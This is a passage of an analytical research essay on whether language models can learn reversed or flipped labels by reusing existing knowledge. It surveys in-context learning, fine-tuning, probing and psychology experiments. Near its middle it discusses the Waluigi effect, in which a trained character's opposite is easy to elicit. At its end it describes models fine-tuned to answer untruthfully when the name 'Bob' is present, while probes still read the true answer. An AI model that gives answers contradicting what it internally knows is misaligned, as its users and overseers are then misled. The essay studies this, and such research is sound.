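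The example assumes its conclusion, because its only adjustable number is the one that reverses everything, and m is fixed. A full network has billions of weights, and training may change the features behind m, with or without changing the sign. Achille and colleagues warn about this gap between description and training. In their framework, the distance between two tasks is a lower bound on how hard it is to move from one to the other, and they give examples of tasks that are close together but that a learner taking small local steps can't move between.

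We can rule out that obstacle for classifiers with fixed features, because the loss is then a convex function of the last layer's weights. Gradient descent has no separate valleys to get stuck in, and it can approach the permuted layer as easily as any other. On the way, a binary classifier passes through a stage of guessing, as s did at 0.01. We have no such guarantee when training changes the whole network.

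### Earlier forms of the argument

The argument is older than the present dispute about language models, and people have reached it from quite different directions.

Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, wanted to predict how well an image classifier trained on one set of labels would transfer to another set on the same images. They keep the network's features fixed and retrain only the classifier on top. They then prove that

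fit on new labels ≥ fit on old labels − H(Y | Z)

Fit here means the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct training labels. Z stands for the old labels and Y for the new ones. When the new labels are a one-to-one renaming of the old ones, H(Y | Z) is zero, so the best retrained classifier fits the new labels at least as well as the original fitted the old. This is the easiest transfer in the paper's toy examples. The proof builds a classifier that converts the old model's probabilities into probabilities for the new labels, using how often each old label occurs with each new one. For a label flip, that classifier is T(f(x)).

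Tran and colleagues tested the measure on 437 image tasks and found that it correlated strongly with how well transfer worked. This is good support for the second term of the sum above, the recurring term. It isn't evidence about the one-off term, because H(Y | Z) is zero for every permutation, whether of two labels or a thousand. It also doesn't show how many examples retraining needs. Because the measure compares only labels, it can't capture any difficulty that comes from a network's strong prior or from the ordinary meanings of the label words.

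Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong work, encountered the flip while studying a different problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a model represents as true without using any correct answers. They turned each yes/no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one "No", and trained a small probe on the model's internal activations to give each statement a probability of being true. The training favored probabilities that added up to 1 and were far from 50/50.

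A probe that meets both requirements perfectly will still meet them if we replace every probability p with 1 − p. The method can therefore find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it can't determine which end is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the predictions and kept the better one. The average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. Reversing the labels, a one-bit change, would have lowered the same probes' score to 28.8%, even though they would have separated true and false statements equally well.

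They also suggest a way to recover the missing bit without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends of the direction, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The end where the joined statement lands is therefore the false one. This also means that a reversal takes only 1 bit if the answers are logically independent. To stay consistent, a model that reversed truth everywhere would also have to exchange "and" with "or". Ratings of separate film reviews have few logical connections, so they are unusually easy to reverse.

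The bit is also useless if the probe has found the wrong direction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after the method's clean-up step may not be the knowledge the experimenter wants. Choosing the sign of some other feature would give neither correct answers nor reversed ones. More generally, T is useful only when applied to the right f.

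The third precedent is about characters. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argues that training a chatbot to have some desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. Nardo pictures a character as a list of traits, each with a value attached, such as "polite, +0.8" or "deceitful, −0.2". Specifying what politeness or deceit is takes a great many bits, while the value may take only one. In Nardo's phrase, "Traits are complex, valences are simple." After someone has spent the bits needed to specify a well-behaved character, its opposite requires only the changes of sign. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply to the post, gives the claim as an inequality,

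S(waluigi | luigi) ≪ S(waluigi)

where the luigi is the character the developers wanted, the waluigi is its opposite, and S measures complexity.

This is almost exactly the description-length argument, with the character in place of f. But it is informal, and Nardo's evidence for the wider effect is largely anecdotal. It also doesn't distinguish between reversing every trait and reversing only some. If a character has 50 traits, one instruction reverses them all, but specifying an arbitrary subset to reverse takes up to 50 bits. That is still short compared with a definition of politeness, but the description now gets longer as the number of separate reversals grows.

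Nardo concedes that what happens inside a language model probably depends less on Kolmogorov complexity than on a "semiotic" complexity, which is based on the probability the model itself assigns to a character. The Bayesian example used this second kind of complexity. The flip was one of only two rules, but it still took 10 bits to specify because the learner had assigned it a low probability. The complexity of T therefore depends on the model's own probabilities, and it can be high even when the rule is short.

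### What fast learning is evidence for

If training on a few flipped labels produces high accuracy on new reviews, we can rule out that the model lacked f. But the model would have learned quickly whether it already had a separate skill for giving reversed ratings or added a swap to its ordinary ratings, so the result shouldn't change how likely we think one explanation is relative to the other.

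Fast learning of a contradicting target is evidence that the model already had f and that T was available to it, but not that it already knew the target. "Available" means that the model's prior gives T enough weight for a few examples to select it, and that training can reach T in small steps. This is a weaker claim than saying the model had reversed a rating before, but a stronger one than saying T is short to state in English.

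The number of labels affects how far fast learning is evidence about f as well as T. With two labels, the starting score of 5% already establishes f, so the speed of learning is mostly evidence about T. With ten labels, a starting score of 0% is much weaker evidence for f. Always avoiding one label out of ten requires only 0.15 bits of information per example (log₂ 10 − log₂ 9), while naming the right class requires 3.32. A model could avoid that label with a very crude grasp of the classes, so fast learning here is also evidence for f.

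Slow learning is informative for the same reason. If a model starts at 5% accuracy on reversed reviews and needs thousands of examples to improve, it can't be learning slowly because it lacks f. Either the model gives the swap far less weight than the swap's short description would suggest, or training has trouble reaching it. In both cases, the second step was not easy for that model to learn.

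## The view that overriding a prior is hard and is itself an ability

Many language models handle the swap badly when they see it only in a prompt. Some keep giving the ordinary answers, others drop to chance, and a few follow the swapped labels fairly well. These differences suggest that overriding a prior is a separate ability, which a model can lack even if it rates reviews accurately. If so, we can't judge how hard the swap is for a model by how short its description is.

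### Scale and instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in their prompts, from none to all, on six tasks with two possible labels. Flipping half the labels amounts to labelling at random, so a model that follows its examples should give mostly swapped answers once the share passes one half. The GPT-3 models, including the largest with about 175 billion parameters, never did this. Their accuracy fell only to chance, even when every label in the prompt was flipped. Text-davinci-002 gave swapped answers 77.5% of the time, so it clearly did more than lose its prior.

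Wei and colleagues concluded that overriding a prior is an ability that emerges with scale. They found this surprising because larger models presumably have stronger priors. But a larger model may also classify reviews more accurately, which would give it more evidence from each label that the labels are swapped. The view that overriding a prior is a small step from existing knowledge can therefore account for some of the trend. That view is harder to reconcile with small models that already classify reviews well but hardly respond to flipped labels, such as Gemma-3-4B in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*.

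The evidence on scale is also less clear-cut than the conclusion. Wei and colleagues classed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaved like the small ones, which makes the link with size partly a matter of definition. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. The comparison is cleaner for Google's PaLM, whose three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) share the same training data. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy on the ordinary labels fell as low as 31%, meaning it gave the swapped label up to 69% of the time.

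Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on tasks phrased as instructions, weakened this ability. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did no better than chance at any size. Yet it was better than PaLM at learning labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, by 9.6 percentage points at 8 billion parameters.

This is better evidence for the view than the trend with model size, because Flan-PaLM did worse only when the labels' ordinary meanings conflicted with the examples. If it had been worse at learning from examples in general, it should have done worse with "foo" and "bar" too.

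*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* describes a way to restore the lost ability. The experimenters took 22 language datasets, replaced the labels with symbols from a pool of about 30,000, and removed the instructions, so the model could infer the task only from the examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on these prompts for 1,000 to 4,000 steps. Although none of the prompts contained flipped labels, accuracy on new tasks with flipped labels rose by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one.

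So a model can get better at following flipped labels without being trained on them. But accuracy started far below chance and, on average, rose only to about chance. A model would improve in the same way if it stopped using the labels' ordinary meanings and learned nothing from the examples. On a few datasets the tuned models did much better than chance, so some of them must have learned the flipped rule. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels, and the paper suggests that tuning may have overridden some of its prior knowledge. For that model, at least, part of the gain on flipped labels may have come from a weaker prior.

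### A cost that more examples do not remove

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that language models don't learn to predict flipped labels as confidently as ordinary ones. They tested LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models with every number of examples from zero up to as many as fit in the prompt, and recorded the models' probabilities as well as their answers. A learner whose confident prior caused only a one-time loss in prediction should eventually predict both kinds of label equally confidently.

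Accuracy on flipped labels rose significantly above chance, so Kossen and colleagues reject the claim that small models don't change their predictions when they see flipped labels. But the models' confidence levelled off lower than with ordinary labels, and more examples did not close the gap. Kossen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised the entropy of LLaMa-2-7B's predictions by 0.52 and that of LLaMa-2-70B's by 0.17. If they used natural logarithms, the maximum for a two-way choice is 0.69, so the smaller model remained very unsure.

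This penalty recurs with every review. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on ordinary reviews but never more than 80% on flipped ones. Each correct label on a flipped review then carries at least 0.32 bits of surprise instead of 0.07, which adds at least 250 bits or so over 1,000 reviews. The one-time penalty for a confident prior was about 9 bits.

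Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context examples cannot overcome what the model inferred about labels in pretraining. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because each experiment had to stop when the prompt was full. Still, the levelling off is hard to explain if the model can apply the swap without difficulty once it has learned it.

They also tested whether labels that contradict a prior are harder to learn than labels that are only unfamiliar. When they replaced the film labels with A and B, the models learned either assignment about equally easily, more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones. In another experiment, the models had to tell which of two people had written a message. This task cannot have been in the pretraining data because the messages were private and came from two of the researchers. All but one of the models beat chance. In-context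 learning can thus pick up quite new relationships between texts and labels, but it has particular trouble with flipped labels.

Another experiment changed the rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts began with ordinary labels and ended with flipped ones, some did the opposite, and some alternated. When a model had seen equal numbers of each, it tended to favour whichever rule had come last. A learner that updates by Bayes' rule would reach the same odds in any order, because it would be multiplying the same factors. The idealised learner that needed only a few flipped labels is therefore at best a rough model of in-context learning.

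*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* keeps the Bayesian framework but lets each further example count for less. After N examples, the model's belief in the target rule is

log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

where b is the log odds before any examples, γ is the weight of the evidence and α is the discount on later examples. With α = 0, every example counts equally, as it did for the idealised learner, which started at odds of 1 to 999 and favoured the flip after three labels. With α = 0.5, an invented value, and the same γ, it would need about 6. At odds of one to a million, it would need about 22 instead of 5. A very confident prior can therefore be expensive if later examples add little.

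The paper fitted this formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples in the prompt. One task was financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" reassigned, and the formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. This is the task that needed substantially more examples than a change of persona. The difficulty could come from b, if the model initially gives the reassignment a very low probability, or from γ, if each reassigned label is weak evidence. The number of examples alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the model can learn the reassignment from a long enough prompt.

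The difficulty of overriding a prior might also be specific to one kind of network. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to look back at each earlier word. State-space models compress the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size, and hybrids combine the two methods. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave flipped labels to seven models spanning all three kinds, each with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. All seven improved with flipped examples, the transformers most, and Wang and colleagues conclude that all of them can learn unseen associations in context.

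However, they measured improvement from each model's score without any examples, and a model with any grasp of the task should start below chance on flipped labels. A model that went from 30% to 50% would show a large gain just by no longer giving the ordinary answers. Two of the models, Mamba2 and Zamba2, gained almost nothing from ordinary examples but did gain from flipped ones, as we would expect if the flipped examples had weakened the prior without teaching the new rule. The experiment shows that flipped labels affect all three kinds of network, but this kind of improvement doesn't establish that a model learned the flip.

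### An override rate that is always zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* makes the strongest claim that overriding a prior is hard. It tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly 0% in every condition. The paper concludes that few-shot prompts fail to override the meanings of labels in models of this size.

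The paper defines the rate as the probability that an answer meets two conditions at once:

override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = swapped label)

The true label for a rave review is "positive" and the swapped label is "negative", so no answer can match both. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the experiment moved every label to a different one. The override rate is therefore 0% by definition, whether a model flips every answer perfectly, ignores the examples or guesses, and it gives no evidence about any model.

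The paper's other central finding is that models cannot follow the flipped examples without losing accuracy. With two labels, this is also a matter of arithmetic, because the paper measures accuracy against the true labels and so counts every answer that follows the flip as an error. On film sentences from SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flip 52.6% of the time and was scored as accurate the other 47.4%.

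Subtracting each raw accuracy from 100% gives the share of answers that matched the swapped label. The table lists this share for four of the models on SST-2.

| Model | After 1 flipped example | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 | Accuracy after 8 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (pretrained only) | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% | 92.5% |
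| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% | 91.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 90.7% |

After eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was at chance, as the flat average suggests. But its share of swapped answers had risen by 21 points since the fourth example, and the share was still rising for all eight models in the study when the experiment stopped. The belief-dynamics formula predicts an S-shaped rise, and a model halfway up such a curve would score about 50% for a while before flipping most answers. Wei and colleagues gave their models 32 examples, and Kossen and colleagues filled the prompt with examples. Eight are too few to show where these models would have levelled off.

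The instruction in the prompts also worked against the flip. Every prompt, flipped or not, began by describing the model as a sentiment classifier and telling it to classify the review as positive or negative, so a model that kept giving ordinary ratings was following the instruction. This may partly explain why the pretrained Llama followed the flipped examples more often than its instruction-tuned version did. The effect in PaLM goes in the same direction.

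We can estimate how often each model swapped its answer. Let a be its accuracy after ordinary examples and r the share of reviews on which it swaps. If it is equally likely to swap a right rating and a wrong one, its score on the swapped labels is

score = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

and solving for r gives

r = (score + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

For Llama, r is about 65% in the pretrained version and 53% in the instruction-tuned one. It is 37% for Mistral, 11% for Gemma-3-4B, and about 84% for text-davinci-002, based on the averages from Wei and colleagues. These are rough estimates, since flipped examples might also make a model worse at judging sentiment. But Gemma-3-4B and the pretrained Llama rate ordinary reviews almost equally well, yet differ sixfold in how often they swap. Size doesn't explain the difference within the Gemma family, because both the 1-billion and 12-billion versions matched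 the swapped label more often than the 4-billion one. These comparisons support the view that following a flip is distinct from understanding reviews, although the paper's headline number does not.

### Training on the flipped answers

The failures so far all came from prompting, but the argument that the swap is easy was mostly about training. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared prompting and training on a flipped task. Each question lists some steps and turns and asks whether someone who follows them ends up back at the start. In the flipped version, the correct answer is "No" if they do and "Yes" if they don't.

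Gemma-2-27B began below chance with each of three methods: examples in a prompt, fine-tuning on individual questions and answers, and a combined method that fine-tuned it on prompts already containing several examples. It continued to do very badly with prompting alone, but did significantly better with both kinds of fine-tuning, especially the combined method. The prompts contained no instruction to answer in the ordinary way, so prompting didn't have the extra disadvantage it had in *Semantic Anchors*.

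Failures in prompts are not good evidence that a contradicting target is hard in general, because the same model that could barely use the flipped answers as examples could learn from them as training data. But training also gets more use out of each label, since Bornschein and colleagues allowed up to 15 training steps for every new example. Learning the flipped answers may therefore need little information but a fair amount of optimisation.

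With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning seemed to be ahead of the methods that used examples in the prompt, but only because it scored near chance while they scored below it. Bornschein and colleagues explain that the models with examples in the prompt were solving the navigation problem correctly but had not yet learned the inversion, so they gave the wrong label.

In another run, Bornschein and colleagues began each example, in both training and testing, with a warning that all the answers were flipped and that the model should reply with the opposite of what it thought was right. The warning significantly improved both kinds of fine-tuning. It contains nothing about navigation, so it can only have helped with the inversion. It is almost literally an instruction to compute T(f(x)), and the improvement suggests that the model could use such an instruction.

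Kossen and colleagues also told models about the flip, but only in prompts, without any training. The instructions helped at first but stopped making a difference as the number of examples grew. Stating the rule apparently reduces the number of examples the model needs to infer it, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that remains after many examples.

The navigation results don't completely isolate the effect of the inversion. On the unflipped version, Bornschein and colleagues measured accuracy on each new example just before training on it, and it averaged 65.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 84.8% for the combined method. Gemma-2-27B was therefore much less reliable at navigation than the Llama models were at film reviews, so some of the improvement on the flipped task may have come from better navigation.

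### Noticing, applying and knowing the task

A model can fail on flipped labels because it doesn't detect the remapping. The prompt may include too few examples, or it may describe the ordinary task. The model then gives its usual answers, so it scores well below chance if it is good at the ordinary task. More examples or a plain statement of the rule should help.

A model can also detect the remapping but apply it unreliably. The ordinary meaning of "positive" may still bias its answers toward the old label on some reviews or lower its confidence on all of them. In that case, stating the rule or adding more examples should not help much.

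A model may also fail the flipped task because it lacks the base competence. It then does badly on the ordinary task too, and its failure on the flipped one isn't evidence about its ability to contradict a prior. If its accuracy on the ordinary task is 50%, r can't be estimated because the denominator is zero. The model would score 50% on the flipped task whether it swapped all its answers or none of them.

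The experiments measure these difficulties in different combinations.

| Experiment | Difficulty it measures |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, flipped labels in prompts | Noticing and applying together; good ordinary scores rule out a lack of base competence in the large models |
| *Symbol tuning* | Mainly noticing, since it trains models to infer the task from examples; a score near chance leaves applying unsettled |
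| Kossen and colleagues, probabilities over long prompts | Mainly applying, because the gap remains after many examples |
| *Belief Dynamics*, reassigned financial labels | Mainly noticing, as the number of examples before the model switches rules |
| Wang and colleagues, state-space and hybrid models | How far examples weaken the ordinary answers; gains over a baseline below chance don't separate the three difficulties |
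| *Semantic Anchors* | Mainly noticing, from at most eight examples and against the prompt's own instruction |
| Bornschein and colleagues, flipped navigation | All three together; the comparison with and without a warning bears mainly on noticing |

It is hard to tell from average scores whether a model failed to notice or failed to apply. An r of 53% could mean that the model swaps every answer after about half the prompts and none after the rest, which would be a failure to notice. Or the model could swap about half its answers after every prompt, which would be a failure to apply. Both *Semantic Anchors* and Wei and colleagues drew new examples for each test question, so the two cases can't be distinguished from their averages.

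If a model is slow to notice that a prior is wrong, that is weak support for a separate ability to override priors, because even a perfect learner needs evidence before it abandons a sensible assumption. It is much better support if the model notices but still contradicts the prior unreliably. The most persuasive evidence of this is the gap that Kossen and colleagues found, but it comes from prompting models from 2023 and earlier. None of these experiments measured whether the gap remains after fine-tuning on film reviews.

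If overriding a prior is itself an ability, learning the reversed task would require the model to get better at swapping labels as well as to choose the swap. This skill may transfer between tasks, since symbol tuning made models better at following flipped labels on tasks they had not trained on. A model that acquired it from reversed film reviews would have learned something new about how to answer against a label's usual meaning, but nothing more about films.

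## Whether the old knowledge survives and is reused

If a model learns to rate film reviews in reverse by swapping its ordinary ratings, it should still compute the ordinary rating f(x) internally, and its reversed answers should depend on that rating. If it switched to a separate, ready-made skill for reversed ratings instead, it might still be able to compute f, but its answers wouldn't depend on it. Psychologists tested a similar pair of explanations in the 1950s on rats, children and college students.

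### Reversal shifts

*Vertical and Horizontal Processes in Problem Solving* (Kendler and Kendler, 1962) reviews these experiments. In a version for children, two cups differ in size and brightness, and the experimenter rewards the child for choosing, say, the large cup, whether it is black or white. Once the child has learned this, the experimenter changes the rule. In a *reversal shift*, size still matters, but the child must now choose the small cup to get the reward. In a *nonreversal shift*, size no longer matters, and the child must choose the black cup.

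A child who keeps choosing the large cup after a reversal is always wrong. After a nonreversal shift, the same child is right half the time, because the large cup is sometimes the black one. So if the difficulty of a new rule depended on how many old answers it contradicts, reversals would be harder than nonreversal shifts. They are harder for rats but easier for college students.

The lucky rewards complicate the comparison because they reinforce the old habit during a nonreversal shift. Buss, who reported the students' advantage on reversals in 1953, thought these rewards explained it. But students still learned reversals faster in later experiments that eliminated the rewards.

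Kendler and Kendler explain this by *mediation*, an unobserved step between seeing the cups and choosing one. A student first responds inwardly to size, and that response then cues the choice. A reversal changes only the second link, while a nonreversal shift requires two new links. On this account, a rat connects the sight of the cup directly to the choice. To reverse, it has to weaken a strong habit and build up the opposite one, which starts out much weaker. This is nearly the same proposal as T(f(x)), with the response to size as f.

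On average, kindergarten children learned both shifts at about the same rate, but the results differed greatly between children who had learned the first rule quickly and those who had learned it slowly.

| Average trials to learn the second rule | Reversal | Nonreversal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learners of the first rule | 6.0 | 15.5 |
| Slow learners of the first rule | 24.4 | 9.0 |

The fast learners took longer than the slow learners on the nonreversal shift, so they weren't simply faster at everything. Kendler and Kendler think the fast learners had begun to mediate and the slow learners hadn't. Nursery-school children, like rats, found the nonreversal shift easier than the reversal shift. When another experiment let children respond in either way after learning the first rule, the share who reversed rose fairly modestly, from 37.5% at age three to 62.5% at age ten.

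A further experiment suggests that the swap is easy only if people have already learned the steps before it. Two patterns flashed too briefly for anyone to see both, so people had to look at the correct one, respond to its relevant feature and press a key. People who had to learn only a new key press found the shift easy, while those who also had to learn where to look, which feature mattered, or both did much worse. These last three groups did about equally badly.

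Some children also said the correct answer aloud while picking the wrong cup, in a few cases for many trials in a row. Those children had the relevant knowledge, but it had no effect on their choice. If we had only recorded what they said, we might have concluded that this knowledge was guiding their choices.

Sirois and Shultz (2006), in *Preschoolers out of adults*, test an alternative to mediation called "spontaneous overtraining", in which adults keep practising the first rule beyond what the task requires. In three of their experiments, adults given a distracting second task performed about as preschoolers would without one. These adults carried over what they had learned about which dimension mattered only when the second stage introduced new attributes. A defender of mediation could reply that the distraction interrupted the mediating step. Still, the experiments make fast reversal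 weaker evidence for a separate inner step, because extra practice might produce the same speed.

Animals also get better at reversing with practice. After enough reversals, rats in a maze needed only one error before switching to the newly rewarded side. This looks like what symbol tuning did for language models, and it fits the view that contradicting an old answer is partly a skill. But all these experiments infer the inner step from how fast the subject learns, while in a neural network we can look for it directly.

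### Wrappers around a counting skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, describe a fine-tuned task as g(f(x)), where f is a capability from pretraining and g is what fine-tuning adds. Their g corresponds to T. They call g a *wrapper* if it is a small, localised change on top of f, and mention negation as an example.

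Nobody knows exactly which capabilities a large language model has, so Jain and colleagues mostly used small networks whose capabilities they had chosen. They made some with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into transformer weights. They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, where a marker at the start of each string indicated what to count, such as the a's, b's or c's.

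They then fine-tuned the networks to count b's. In some or all of the training strings, the b's outnumbered the a's by exactly one. A network could therefore learn to count b's, or it could remap its old skill by counting a's as before and adding one.

The solution a network found depended on its pretraining. If only one in a thousand counting examples in pretraining required counting b's, the fine-tuned network did well only on strings where the planted relation held. Networks pretrained on more of these examples learned to count b's properly, provided that some of the fine-tuning strings broke the relation.

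Jain and colleagues looked for the old skill with a linear probe on the networks' activations. In most conditions, the probe could read the number of a's about as well after fine-tuning as before. They tested this on strings without the planted relation, so the number of b's wouldn't give away the answer. The probe did noticeably worse only when the network had taken the shortcut and fine-tuning had used the larger of two learning rates (one-tenth of the pretraining rate rather than one-hundredth).

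Next they searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve performance on the old task. After fine-tuning at the smaller rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count a's, and its performance on the new task fell correspondingly. This is their best evidence for a wrapper, because such a small change could hardly have rebuilt a skill that fine-tuning had destroyed.

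They also trained the networks on the old task again. They describe the old capability as returning after "only a few gradient steps", but recovery took longer than that suggests. After 10,000 iterations of fine-tuning, networks with plenty of earlier practice on b's recovered the old task in 100 to 1,000 iterations. Networks that had taken the shortcut, which are the ones with a wrapper, needed about 3,000. That is only about a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a comparison network that had learned to count b's and then had to learn a's, and that network succeeded only at the larger learning rate.

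The results on more realistic models are similar. Jain and colleagues trained small models on the TinyStories dataset to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists. In the cleanest comparison, the fine-tuned model and a control that had never seen twists in pretraining both began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 iterations of training to write twists, the fine-tuned model included them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 iterations the figures were 69% and 44%, but after 3,000 the control was slightly ahead, at 81% to 75%. Some of the other fine-tuning had left twists in 44% or even 69% of stories, so those models had much less to recover.

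These experiments give good evidence that f survives gentle fine-tuning, and some indirect evidence that the new answers use it. A network that answers correctly only when the b's outnumber the a's by one is clearly not just counting b's. The obvious alternative is that it adds one to its old count of a's. In the Tracr networks, Jain and colleagues saw that attention stayed on the a's after fine-tuning at the smaller learning rate. But in the pruning experiment they removed the wrapper and left f in place, so the result shows what the network could still do without the wrapper and only suggests how it had been producing the new answers.

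### New class labels on old features

We can be more confident that the old knowledge is used in few-shot image classifiers. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) studied MAML, a method that trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn the next one from a few examples. Each task might have five classes of images, one for each of the network's outputs. The third output could stand for "frog" in one task and "boat" in the next, so the last layer has to change. Raghu and colleagues asked whether the earlier layers change too.

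In experiments by Raghu and colleagues, a network's earlier layers hardly changed when it learned a new task. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, these layers scored above 0.9 when compared before and after learning, while the last layer scored below 0.5. The researchers then froze all the earlier layers, so only the last could adapt. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.0% with five examples per class, and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one. Guessing would give 20%.

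They could even discard the last layer and have the network compare a new image's features with those of the labelled examples, giving the most weight to the labels of the most similar ones. This version scored 62.2% with five examples and 48.0% with one. No weights change, so the network gets the new labels entirely from the examples and tells the images apart using only what it learned in earlier training.

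When the earlier layers are frozen, the network has to compute its new answers from the old features, so it must be reusing them. However, the classes in the test tasks are new to the network as well as newly numbered, so the task involves more than relabelling. MAML also trains specifically for this kind of reshuffling. In the version without a last layer, features from ordinary classification training did worse than MAML's, reaching 54.4% with five examples, though this still beat the 43.2% from an untrained network. The network also has no confident prior to override, because no output slot has a usual meaning.

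Reusing old features also seems to work less well as the new task moves further from the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a method that fixes the last layer and forces the earlier layers, which compute the features, to change. BOIL outperformed MAML on tasks from a different domain. Reversed film reviews come from the same domain as ordinary ones, so we'd expect reuse to work better for them than for tasks from a different domain.

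### Right answers inside models that answer wrongly

A language model has a prior to override. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens to a model's ordinary answer when the examples in its prompt are wrong. They used 14 classification datasets, including SST-2, and gave every example of a class the same wrong label. To see what a model would answer partway through its computation, they fed the activations after each layer directly into its final decoding step. This technique, the *logit lens*, is a stricter test than a probe because it finds only answers in a form the model can decode.

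In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, correct and incorrect examples led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. Accuracy then diverged, and the later layers made the answers worse when the examples were incorrect. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy on the true labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Halawi and colleagues found the same pattern in the ten other models they tested, and they suggest that a model may represent the right answer internally but output the wrong one.

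The reported averages only partly support this account. With correct examples, the shortened GPT-J scored 64.0%, so by layer 16 the incorrect examples had already lowered its score by 16 points, more than half of the 28-point drop in the full model. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers recovered less than one point, well within the margin of error. The middle layers favor the true answer more than the final ones do, but they don't contain an intact copy of f's answers.

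Halawi and colleagues traced much of GPT-J's later decline to a few attention heads. These heads attend from the new input to the labels of earlier examples in the same class, and make those labels more likely. Removing five of them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads made hardly any difference. Halawi and colleagues had picked the heads using only a toy task about plants, sports and animals, so the heads' effect on other datasets is good evidence that their function is general.

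The heads need information about the new input's class to find earlier examples of the same class, so the wrong answer still depends on the model's grasp of the classes. But the heads copy a label from the prompt, much as Raghu and colleagues' classifier does without its last layer, rather than reversing the model's own answer, "positive". The old answer seems to compete with the copied label more than it contributes to it. If that competition continues after many flipped examples, it could explain why Kossen and colleagues' models' predictions stayed uncertain.

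Halawi and colleagues also tested whether the model simply treats swapped labels as new names. When they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers did no better than chance, whereas with the real words they had favoured the true answer. The words' ordinary meanings therefore still affect the middle layers when the labels are swapped, even if the model's final answer follows the examples.

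*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later added to this account of the mechanism by studying prompts in which every sum is one too high. A model can do this task by adding correctly and then adding one. The study traced which connections between heads affected the answer, and found two more groups of heads that help process false examples. Some of the same heads also help solve ciphers and add in base 8, so removing them to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. They seem to apply rules from the prompt, whether or not those rules contradict what the model would otherwise answer.

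The results above concern prompts, whereas *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studies fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned 96 models, using eight pretrained models and 12 datasets, to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name is "Alice". The errors follow a rule other than swapping right and wrong answers. On reviews, for example, the models answer "positive" in Bob's case if the text contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

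Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answer from the model's activations on Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer even though the model did not. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. Probes on later layers were less reliable and sometimes matched the model's output instead. The best probe's recovery on the harder questions also depended somewhat on the fine-tuning method. It was 76% after adapter training and 69% after training the whole network.

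The review dataset is a particularly clear example of knowledge surviving when the task doesn't need it. Checking a text against a word list doesn't require judging its sentiment, yet probes could still read the correct sentiment when the model answered as Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he needs the true sum, or something equivalent, to give his wrong answer. The probes succeeded on both datasets, so their success alone doesn't show whether Bob needs the knowledge they detect.

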